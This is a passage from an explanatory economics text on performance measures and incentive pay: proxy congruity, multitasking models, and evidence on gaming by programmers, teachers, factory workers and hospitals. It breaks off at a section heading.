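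If he got only new donors and people who had moved, P would be ideal. Even then, the correlation between the totals would be only 0.10 if a few donors later became rich and this luck added a random amount with the same standard deviation to V alone. A high correlation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good proxy.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, credits Baker with clearing up the confusion between a proxy's correlation with value and the incentives it creates. He gives the example of a company's earnings and share price, which may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings would neglect the long run.

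Some evidence comes from the US Job Training Partnership Act, under which officials judged training centres by participants' wages and employment when they left and 13 weeks later. These figures include what participants would have achieved without training, while the programme's value lies in what training adds. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, compared the figures with what training added, using an experiment at 16 centres that randomly assigned accepted applicants to training or a control group.

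Researchers sorted participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and education, and estimated how much training raised each group's earnings and employment. Among women, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with a gain from training that was $578 lower over 18 months, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among men, some of the employment measures tended to be higher in groups that gained more from training. But no measure explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation in training's effect between groups.

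In another chapter of the same volume, Heckman and colleagues explain that short-run measures can point in the wrong direction because a programme that encourages people to continue their education may reduce their earnings at first. The 16 centres volunteered, and many of the group estimates are imprecise. The comparison also can't show whether the targets made staff work harder. However, Heckman and colleagues found six other studies of the question. Four reached very similar conclusions, and two had more mixed results.

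### Several tasks and one measure

In 1994, Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie extended this kind of analysis to several tasks. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described performance measures by those two properties. Only distortion is still a problem when the agent doesn't mind risk.

Suppose an agent puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into another, at a cost of (a₁² + a₂²)/2. His effort adds f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to V and g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ to P. He chooses efforts of bg₁ and bg₂, while the first best is f₁ and f₂. Writing f·g for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, the surplus is b(f·g) − b²(g·g)/2, so the best piece rate is

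b* = (f·g)/(g·g),

and the share of the first-best surplus that it yields is

(f·g)²/[(f·f)(g·g)] = cos²θ.

θ is the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows on a graph with one axis for each task. The share is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Baker proposed the cosine as a measure of congruity. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares the cosine so that the measure gives the share of surplus directly. The formula works for any number of tasks, and it applies to the fundraiser if each kind of list counts as a separate task.

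*Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) repeats a report that AT&T once rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and soon found that their programs were longer than necessary. Suppose a unit of useful programming adds 4 to both V and P, while a unit of padding adds 3 to P and nothing to V. Then the effects on V are f = (4, 0) and the effects on P are g = (4, 3). The first-best surplus is 8, f·g is 16 and g·g is 25.

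| Piece rate | Useful effort | Padding | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 5.12 | 1.28 | 3.84 |
| 0.64 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 10.24 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.28 | 5.12 | 3.84 | 20.48 | 20.48 | 0 |

At the best piece rate of 0.64, the firm gets 64 per cent of the first-best surplus. At a rate of 1, the programmer does the right amount of useful work, but the padding costs him 4.5, which the firm has to cover for him to take the job. At every rate he does three units of padding for every four of useful work, so changing the rate cannot correct the mix.

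Two equally congruent measures can have different best piece rates. Suppose f = (4, 3) and g = (4, 0), so the firm's line count omits a valuable task, such as helping colleagues, and padding is impossible. Congruity is still 0.64, but the best piece rate is 1, because a strong incentive wastes no effort. This assumes that writing more code doesn't make helping harder. The next section covers Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's model, which drops that assumption.

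Some gaming does harm. Gibbons cites Sears, which paid car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, and California officials prepared to close Sears's repair business in the state. If each unit of padding in the programming example reduced V by 3, the best piece rate would fall to 0.28 and the surplus to 0.98. A piece rate of 1 would produce a surplus of −5.5.

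How easily the programmer can game the measure also matters. If harmless padding took a quarter as much effort per unit, the firm could get no more than 31 per cent of the first-best surplus. If it took four times as much, the firm could get 88 per cent. A firm that can't find a better measure may therefore gain by making its current one harder to game, for instance by having a colleague review new code.

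The firm's share also depends on whether it can charge the programmer for the job. At a piece rate of 0.64, his piece-rate pay is 10.24 and his effort costs him 5.12, so the firm takes back the difference by lowering his salary, in this example below zero. Thiele studies an agent who can't pay the principal. By the same reasoning, a firm that couldn't charge the programmer would halve the piece rate to 0.32 and keep 2.56, leaving him 1.28. Ranking the measures by congruity still gives the same order.

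### Combining several measures

Paying on several measures lets the firm correct the mix of effort. Suppose a reviewer counts redundant lines, and each unit of padding adds 3 to the count. The count alone is a poor basis for pay because useful work doesn't affect it. But if the firm pays 1 for each unit of P and deducts 1 for each redundant line counted, padding earns the programmer nothing. He chooses an effort of 4 on useful work and 0 on padding, which is the first best.

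In general, measures can restore the first best if some weighted sum of their effect vectors equals f, that is, if f lies in their span. The weights are then the piece rates. With two tasks, any two measures are enough unless their vectors lie along the same line. With more tasks than measures, the designer may have to use the combination closest to f. Suppose the programmer can also rewrite working code at greater length, which adds 2 to P and nothing to V or the reviewer's count. The best combination pays 0.8 per unit of P and deducts 0.8 per unit of redundancy. It yields 6.4 out of a possible 8, compared with 4.4 from the line count alone.

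In *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, Budde (2007) applies this reasoning to the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and other measures that Robert Kaplan and David Norton recommend for managing firms. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if the agent cannot change one measure without also changing V or another measure in the set. The line count alone fails this test because padding changes it without changing V. Adding the reviewer's count makes the set balanced.

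Budde proves that a balanced set of measures can always achieve the first best if the agent is risk-neutral. Balance means that the effect vector of any one measure is a combination of f and the vectors of the others. Solving for f expresses it as a combination of the measures' vectors, and the coefficients are the piece rates.

Kaplan and Norton worried that a formula might pay a manager well for excelling on a few measures even if the manager neglected the rest. Budde finds no theoretical support for this worry if the scorecard is balanced and the firm chooses the weights correctly. However, if no measure duplicates the others, each needs a non-zero weight, and the firm may not be able to put all of them in a contract because some are harder for a court to check. For example, a court can check audited profits more easily than a reviewer's opinion of what counts as redundant.

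The firm could promise a bonus based on the reviewer's opinion and rely on its reputation to make the promise believable. In the programming example, the contract on lines yields 5.12. A bonus of 2.88 is just enough to move the programmer from padding to the ideal mix and leaves the firm 2.88 better off each period. If the firm broke its promise, it would save 2.88 once and lose 2.88 in every later period. By Budde's analysis, the firm will keep its promise unless its discount rate is above 100 per cent per period.

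If the firm instead dropped the contract on lines of code and relied on the bonus alone, it would have to promise 8. That promise would be believable only if the discount rate were 36 per cent or less. Even a distorted measure is therefore useful alongside personal judgment. Both calculations assume that the firm and the programmer see the extra measure without error.

Van der Stede and Vargus (2007), in *Performance Measure Properties*, report that car dealerships follow much of this advice. In the data on managers' pay, dealerships put the most weight on measures that were less risky, less distorted and harder to manipulate, and they used several bonuses to balance a manager's tasks. They also used rewards decided afterwards, such as promotion, to deter manipulation. These findings show that employers care about these properties, but don't show how much their choices raised profits.

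A principal who can't improve the measures could choose a different agent. In Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, investors care about both profits and social impact, and profits are easier to measure. It may then be best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than the investors do. The investors can reward profits strongly because the manager's own concern for impact balances the incentive to pursue profits.

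### Adding risk and noise

Random variation in P does not affect the best piece rate if the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent dislikes having his pay depend on it, and the principal has to compensate him. In the standard model, this cost is rb²σ²/2, where r measures the agent's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise in P. The best piece rate falls to (f·g)/(g·g + rσ²), and Budde shows that the share of first-best surplus becomes

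cos²θ × (g·g)/(g·g + rσ²).

The second factor measures the precision of P. Noise in V doesn't appear in the formula because the agent's pay doesn't depend on V.

A precise but distorted measure can therefore be better than a noisy one that matches V. Suppose the line count has an rσ² of 6.25. Its share is 0.64 × 0.8, for a surplus of 4.1. The firm could instead pay the programmer based on software sales, which padding doesn't affect. If effort changes sales exactly as it changes V, the first factor is 1. But sales also depend on the market, and if their rσ² is 48, the second factor is 0.25 and the surplus is 2. The firm should pay for lines unless it can reduce the rσ² of sales below about 15.

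Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, proves that a congruent measure is always better than a distorted one with the same signal-to-noise ratio, g·g/σ², only if all tasks are equally difficult and effort on one doesn't make another harder or easier.

Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks creates value, but work on either makes the other easier. One measure responds only to the first task, and another responds equally to both. The squared cosine of the angle between the second measure and value is 1/2, but that measure yields 3/4 of the first-best surplus if the agent is risk-neutral, because some work on the second task is worthwhile anyway. If the two measures have the same signal-to-noise ratio and the agent is risk-averse enough, the second measure is better despite its distortion. A designer should therefore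 work out what the agent would do under each measure instead of relying on the angle alone.

### Giving the agent the principal's own payoff

If the agent's pay equals the principal's value V minus a constant, his effort on any task changes his pay by exactly as much as it changes V, in every state. He therefore chooses the first-best effort, whatever he knows and whatever his tasks cost him.

The simplest way to arrange this is to sell him the enterprise. If the programmer owned the software, he would do four units of useful work and no padding, and he would pay up to 8 for it. This can work even when V can't be written into a contract, because an owner receives V directly from customers and no court has to measure it. But the programmer would need enough money to buy the software and would have to bear all the risk. Budde notes that a manager's contribution to a large firm may be impossible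 to separate from the rest and sell. And an owner cares only about the part of V he can collect, so selling a telephone licence doesn't give the buyer a reason to care about benefits to the public.

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments achieve the same match without a sale. If the others report their values honestly, each agent's payoff is everyone's total value minus a constant, so her interests match those of a principal who wants to maximise that total.

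In the licence auction from the first section, the regulator also wanted to count the public's gain, which was 4 under firm A and 9 under firm B. If he adds these figures to the firms' bids of 10 and 7, the totals are 14 for A and 16 for B, so B wins. B pays 5, the loss its presence causes to A and the public together. Its profit is 2, the amount it adds to the total. A could win only by bidding more than 12, and would then pay 12 for a licence worth 10 to it. Bidding honestly is still a dominant strategy, and the better firm now gets the licence. But the regulator has to estimate the public's gain himself, because each firm would exaggerate the public's gain from its own win if he asked.

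### Estimating the effects from data

Companies with many online users can estimate effects on P and V from past A/B tests, which change something for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) used 554 such tests to judge short-term proxies for a long-term goal. A good proxy often showed a clear effect, usually with the same sign as the effect on the goal. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) found that these two qualities conflict, because proxies that detect short-term effects more easily tend to be worse at detecting changes in the long-term goal.

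This method compares effects instead of totals, but random error can still distort the comparison. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that errors in the estimated effects on the proxy (P) and the goal (V) were correlated. For example, a test group that happens to include more enthusiastic users will look better on both. Suppose the true effects on P and V are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, while the errors each have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.8. The estimated effects will then have a correlation of 0.64. A company can avoid this by estimating the effect on P with one random half of its users and the effect on V with the other half, each with its own control group.

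Past experiments also cover only changes that someone chose to make, and a new reward gives agents a reason to look for other changes. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke (2004) suggest comparing a measure's correlation with the true goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding the measure. They take a fall as a sign of gaming, and they found evidence of it in a public-sector organisation.

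But the correlation between V and P can also rise when the measure is unsafe. Suppose the fundraiser gets all four lists equally often, with no other source of variation. On a salary, he puts in the same effort every day, and the correlation is zero. With a piece rate, he works only on new donors and regular donors, and the correlation rises to 0.58. But half his effort now goes into bringing forward gifts the charity would have received anyway, and he ignores people planning their wills.

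### Looking for actions that move only the proxy

A designer can do the most important part of the test before she has any data:

1. List everything the agent could do to change P or V, including things that nobody does yet.
2. Estimate what a unit of each action would add to P and to V, and what it would cost the agent.
3. Look for actions that raise P without raising V, then for actions that raise V without raising P.
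4. Change the measure to deal with these actions, and recalculate the best piece rate.

Suppose the fundraiser can now choose whom to call, and each action has the same cost as in the earlier examples.

| Action | Effect on V | Effect on P |
|---|---|---|
| Calling new donors | 2 | 2 |
| Asking regular donors to give early | 0 | 2 |
| Discussing wills | 2 | 0 |
| Pressing reluctant people, who later cancel and complain | −1 | 2 |

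The first-best surplus is 4. The designer can compare several ways of changing what counts towards P.

| What counts towards P | Best piece rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| All gifts this month | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| Only gifts from people who gave nothing last year | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Only gifts that donors don't cancel | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only gifts that meet both conditions | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus credit for promised legacies | 1 | 4 |

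If the charity can exclude only one kind of gift, it should exclude cancelled ones, because pressing reluctant people is the action that lowers V. Counting all gifts and crediting promised legacies would yield slightly more, 1.13, but the credit is worth adding only if the charity can tell genuine promises from polite ones.

The result depends heavily on whether the list of actions is complete. If the designer did not think of the fourth action, she would pay 1/2 for every gift and expect a surplus of 1, but the charity would lose 0.5. She should ask people who do the job how they would raise P if they cared about nothing else, and set a lower piece rate until she has seen what agents do.

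## Setting the strength of rewards when some work goes unmeasured

Universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research, so professors have good reason to put research first. Kerr's management article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995) collects cases like this. At one insurance company, managers judged the accuracy of claims payments by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when the company paid too little but rarely when it paid too much, so new clerks soon learned to pay when in doubt.

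Kerr blames many of these cases on managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards, and argues that formal rewards should reinforce the behaviour managers want. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. Either way, a university that can't measure teaching can't pay for it directly, so it can only decide how strongly to reward research. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out how strong that reward should be.

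### When two tasks compete for attention

One of their examples is a teacher who puts effort a₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and a₂ into creative thinking, which nobody can measure. Her class's test score is a₁ plus random noise with variance σ₁². The school pays her a salary plus b₁ for each point. Her effort costs her C(a₁, a₂). As in the previous section, the risk in her pay costs her another rb₁²σ₁²/2, where r is her risk aversion.

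There is some theoretical support for making pay rise in a straight line with the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under their assumptions, no other contract does better if the agent adjusts her effort continuously and can see her results so far. They think their model best describes piece rates and commissions over a period of a month to a year.

The teacher increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs her as much as it earns her. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of each, she chooses

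C₁ = b₁ and C₂ = 0.

She earns nothing for teaching creative thinking, so she does it only up to the point where more would be a burden.

Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ be the rates at which C₁ and C₂ rise with effort on their own tasks, and C₁₂ the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of more effort on the other. If the school raises b₁, she increases a₁ and, to keep C₂ at zero, cuts a₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit she adds to a₁. By the first condition, a₁ then rises by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit of b₁.

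Let B₁ and B₂ be what one more unit of effort on each task adds to V. After allowing for the loss of creative teaching, another unit of a₁ adds B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to V and costs the teacher b₁. The school should raise b₁ until the net gain from her response equals the extra cost of risk:

(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − b₁)/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = rσ₁²b₁.

Solving for b₁ gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

b₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

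Suppose C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5, rσ₁² = 1 and B₁ = 1. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills then displaces half a unit of creative teaching. The last column of the table shows the result for a school that ignores creative thinking and always sets b₁ at 0.57.

| Value of creative teaching (B₂) | Best b₁ | Change in a₁ | Change in a₂ | Gain over fixed pay | Gain if b₁ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
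| 0 | 0.57 | +0.76 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |

When B₂ is 2, the school should not reward test scores. A more accurate test would not change this, because σ₁² appears only in the denominator. If B₂ were 3, the formula would give a negative reward, meaning the school would pay more for lower scores. But a teacher could easily lower scores on purpose, so the school's best option would be to pay a fixed salary.

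The result depends on C₁₂. If it is zero, the best reward is 0.5 however valuable creative teaching is. C₁₂ was also zero in the previous section's example of the programmer whose line count omitted helping colleagues. If C₁₂ is −0.5, perhaps because preparing one kind of lesson makes preparing the other easier, the best reward is 0.86 when B₂ is 1. The school should then pay more for test scores because this also increases creative teaching.

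### Effort that agents supply without pay

The formula applies only if the teacher does some creative teaching without being rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. Kerr also accepts that some employees care about doing their job well whatever the rewards, but calls an employer who benefits from this "a fortunate bystander".

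If the teacher did no creative teaching without being paid for it, a reward for test scores could not displace any, and the best b₁ would be 0.5 however valuable creative teaching was. A strong reward can do the most damage where agents already do a lot of valuable unpaid work, so a principal should find out how much unmeasured work they do before deciding how strongly to reward measured work.

The trade-off is most severe when the agent's cost depends only on the total time he works. Any reward for one task, however small, then makes him abandon the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder working for a bonus would neglect both. A builder on a fixed price doesn't mind how he divides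 his time, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and check their quality, and contracts for them often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design, which would void any deadline.

### Fixed pay or ownership

Fixed pay protects unmeasured work, but the principal gives up the extra measured work that a reward would produce. Sometimes she can avoid this loss by making the agent the owner, as with the programmer in the previous section.

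Holmstrom and Milgrom use fast food as an example. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee has a reason not to neglect the kitchen or drive away regular customers in pursuit of sales, because doing so reduces the value of his own business. A hired manager with the same reward for sales would lack that reason.

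Owning an asset suits an agent who can bear risk, provided the asset's value doesn't fluctuate much for reasons outside the agent's control. The agent's current output must also be fairly easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study of American electronics firms, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using employees was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales.

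### Separating the tasks into different jobs

If one teacher taught only basic skills and another taught only creative thinking, the school could set b₁ at 0.5 for the first and pay the second a fixed salary. It would no longer have to weaken the reward to protect creative teaching.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion for an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with stronger rewards and more work, and the other should get the rest. Only one worker should be responsible for each task, because if both shared it, the employer would have to compensate both for the risk in the same performance measure.

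This remedy fails when the tasks can't be separated. A factory can't assign the speed of an assembly job to one worker and its quality to another, because whoever does the job can always hurry and neglect detail. The model also assumes that luck affects each task independently. When the same luck affects two easily measured tasks, giving them to different people may be better, because the employer can then compare their results.

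### Restricting other activities

An employer can also make people more willing to do unrewarded work by forbidding other uses of their time. Many offices ban personal phone calls, for instance, because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2 per cent of working hours.

Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth 10 to the firm, and t hours of private business at work are worth 16t − 2t² to him. If he earns a commission of 8 for each hour he works, he spends two hours on private business, which is worth 24 to him and costs the firm 20 in lost work. The firm should allow it and pay him a lower salary. On fixed pay he would spend four hours, which would be worth 32 to him and cost the firm 40, so the firm should ban it. Limiting him to an hour and a half would be better than either policy, but only if the firm could enforce the limit.

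Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why a salesman on commission gets more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. But a ban helps only when the principal can do without the competing activity. A school can forbid its teachers to tutor privately during the day, but it can't encourage creative thinking by forbidding them to teach basic skills.

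### Asking someone to judge the work

A supervisor can often recognise good work that no formula captures. As the previous section described, a firm can base a bonus on a reviewer's opinion if the programmer trusts the firm to keep its promise. The supervisor must also be able to see the work, and the assessment must have a large enough effect on pay.

At the insurance company Kerr described, good work made very little difference to pay. Clerks whom managers rated outstanding got an annual rise of 5 per cent, but no more than two in each section could earn that rating. Most got 4 per cent, and even grossly negligent clerks got 3 per cent. Many clerks didn't think one percentage point was worth the effort. However, anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the entire 4 or 5 per cent, so the company got good attendance rather than good work.

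A principal could also hide how much each task counts, so that agents can't safely neglect any of them. A later section examines this approach.

### Choosing a manager who leans the other way

Investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more than they do about a goal that is hard to measure. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) work out how much more the manager should care when the job is a single, indivisible decision, such as how to split a budget.

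Suppose a firm would by default split its budget equally between commercial and environmental projects, but only the manager knows which projects are promising. The firm can pay her according to a measure of each kind of result. As in Baker's model, the quality of a measure depends on the correlation between the effects of spending on the measure and on the true result. This correlation is ρ₁ for commercial projects and ρ₂ for environmental ones. If all these effects have a mean and standard deviation of 1, the best manager is one whose own preferred share for commercial projects is

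0.5 + (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k),

where c and k reflect how much she and the firm dislike departing from their preferred splits. The table assumes that ρ₁ = 0.9, ρ₂ = 0.1 and c = k = 2.

| Manager's preferred share for commercial projects | Pay per unit of commercial measure | Pay per unit of environmental measure | Average share she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as the firm) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 57% |
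| 40% (best for the firm) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 50% |

Because the commercial measure is more accurate, the firm relies on it more, and this pushes a manager who shares the firm's preferences too far towards commercial projects. The second manager leans the other way, which offsets this on average, but she still responds to what she knows about each project.

The firm should choose a manager who shares its preferences if she has no useful private information, if both measures are either perfect or worthless, or if one of the measures reveals exactly how she split the budget. The model assumes that the firm knows what each candidate prefers, but this may be hard to learn when candidates want the job.

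Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that their model explains why firms with environmental commitments often tie little of their executives' pay to environmental results. Critics call this window dressing. Tying little pay to these results is consistent with both explanations, so a better test would be whether these firms also appoint managers with strong environmental preferences.

### Evidence from factories

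*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5 per cent of the output and didn't trace defects to individuals.

After a baseline period, workers received a bonus for each unit above an hourly target in one round and only a letter encouraging them to work hard in another. The bonus averaged about 40 per cent of base pay, and a randomly chosen half of the workers got it first. Inspectors secretly checked every unit, so the workers had no reason to think anyone was watching quality more closely than usual.

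Hourly output was 25.6 per cent above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4 per cent above with only the letter, so the bonus added about 16 percentage points. Hong and colleagues estimate that it also raised the defect rate by 72 per cent compared with the letter. The 72 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects and the researchers had to add a tiny number to each rate before taking logarithms. But they found the same pattern using the rates themselves, which averaged 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus.

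At these rates, if each unit could have only one defect, 100 units made with the letter would contain 1.2 defects, and 116 units made with the bonus would contain about 1.9. The firm would get roughly one extra defect for every 24 extra units. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, it would gain unless a defect cost it more than 24 extra units were worth. A defect might cost that much in a brake or a medicine, but probably not in a wall clock.

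The bonus's effect depended on how workers were already paid. Among those on a fixed hourly wage, it raised output by 29 per cent and the defect rate by 97 per cent. Among those on piece rates, it raised output by only 3.7 per cent and had no significant effect on defects. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on a fixed wage. The researchers suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing nearly as much as they could. However, the factories had chosen their own pay systems, so other differences between them may have contributed.

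Many earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because workers often knew that their employers could observe quality. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List found no trade-off between quantity and quality on tasks where managers could see the quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees worked faster and their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was no worse, but their comments to authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter.

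A principal may therefore be able to protect unrewarded work just by observing it, especially if agents expect to keep working for her. She can also repeat Hong and colleagues' experiment before adopting a reward, by offering it to a random group and secretly checking the work it doesn't cover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by C₁₂/C₂₂. If the lost work is worth more to her than the extra unit, she shouldn't offer the reward.

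### Evidence from schools

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 Kenyan primary schools, of which 50, chosen at random, took part in a prize scheme for two years. Teachers won prizes worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary if their school did well on district exams or improved enough. Pupils who missed an exam counted as having very low scores, so that schools would not discourage weak pupils from attending. (Hospitals with public report cards face a similar temptation to avoid difficult patients, which the next section covers.)

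The table compares the two groups of schools in the second year.

| Outcome | Difference in prize schools |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Pupils taking the district exam | +7.0 percentage points |
| District exam scores | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Scores on a separate exam that didn't count | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Test preparation sessions | +7.4 percentage points |
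| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points |
| Pupils with homework | −0.8 percentage points |

The last two differences and the one on the separate exam are too small to distinguish from chance. About two-thirds of the improvement on the prize formula came from more pupils taking the exam. The programme didn't reduce the number of pupils who dropped out, and the improvement on the formula disappeared after the prizes ended.

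The teachers' response was narrow, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that it harmed other learning, possibly because teachers held the extra sessions outside normal hours. About 20 per cent of teachers were absent on a typical day, so many probably had time to add sessions without teaching less. Some harm is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the separate exam runs from a loss of 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of 0.11. Even if there was no harm, the prizes may not have been worth their cost, because pupils did not clearly learn more.

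Results elsewhere differ. In a randomised trial in India, described by Glewwe and colleagues, Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on unfamiliar questions about concepts and in subjects for which teachers received no rewards. In Kentucky, Koretz estimated gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined rewards, but much smaller gains on another test. Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether the programmes, the countries or the methods of measurement explained the difference between the Kenyan and Indian results.

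Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for Chicago classes with unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, they used tests of pupils in grades 3 to 7 to identify staff who had probably altered answer sheets. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

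Jacob and Levitt warn especially against strong rewards with sharp cut-offs. If a teacher's class is one point short of the target for a bonus of 1,000, altering a few answers earns her the full 1,000. If she instead gets 20 for each point, the same change earns her 20. A principal who can't avoid a cut-off can at least check results independently. For *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002), students in over 100 Chicago classrooms took a second test, so the schools could compare the new scores with the originals.

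## Measuring performance when agents choose which cases count

The Kenyan prize scheme had to discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exam. The same temptation arises whenever a principal judges an agent by an average and the agent chooses which cases count toward it. The agent can raise the average by turning away unpromising cases, without lying or wasting effort on padding.

### Published death rates for bypass surgery

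New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for patients' recorded illnesses so that a hospital with sicker patients would not automatically look worse.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why a hospital might gain by avoiding sick patients even when its results are adjusted for patients' health. Doctors know things that the records leave out, such as how complicated a patient's diabetes is. If good and bad surgeons differ mainly in their results with very sick patients, a bad surgeon who takes only healthier ones will look almost as good as the rest. Even if the adjustment is right on average, sick patients' results vary more, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a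 surgeon's reputation.

Dranove and colleagues tested whether this happened using records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Studying only bypass patients would have been misleading, because hospitals choose them, so the researchers also followed 1.77 million people admitted with heart attacks. Many of these patients are candidates for a bypass, and hospitals have little say in who arrives because a heart attack is an emergency.

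Earlier illness was measured by hospital spending on each patient in the year before admission. After publication began, this spending fell by 4 to 5 per cent among bypass patients, relative to other states, but did not fall among heart attack patients. The population had not become healthier, so surgeons were choosing healthier patients.

The table shows the estimated effects on heart attack patients within a year of admission. Dranove and colleagues counted patients as sicker if they had also been in hospital during the previous year. Angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery, opens the artery with a balloon.

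| Outcome | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Angioplasty | −1.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Readmission with heart failure | −0.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Readmission with another heart attack | −0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Death | +0.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Hospital spending | +2.9% | +6.2% |

The rise in heart failure among sicker patients is large, given that only about 9 per cent of all heart attack patients were readmitted with it. The effects on deaths are too small to distinguish from chance. But if the report cards influenced New York's doctors only from 1993, after surgeons' names had been published, the estimated death rate among sicker patients rises by a statistically significant 0.8 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures for sick patients,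 who got less effective treatment and got it later.

Meanwhile, the one-year death rate among patients who had a bypass fell by about one percentage point. A state that looked only at this proxy would have judged the scheme a success, as several earlier studies did, even though results for heart attack patients as a whole got worse.

One benefit of the report cards was that sicker heart attack patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which suggests that more of these patients reached hospitals equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

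The harm to sicker patients still appears when the comparison includes only three neighbouring states, though the rise in spending is then no longer statistically significant. Only two states had these report cards, so another change in their cardiac care could explain part of the result. The study is also less informative about patients who had not had heart attacks, because heart attack patients received only about a quarter of elderly people's bypasses. Dranove and colleagues add that they observed at most the first four years, before weaker surgeons had much time to improve or leave the field.

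### Later evidence on report cards

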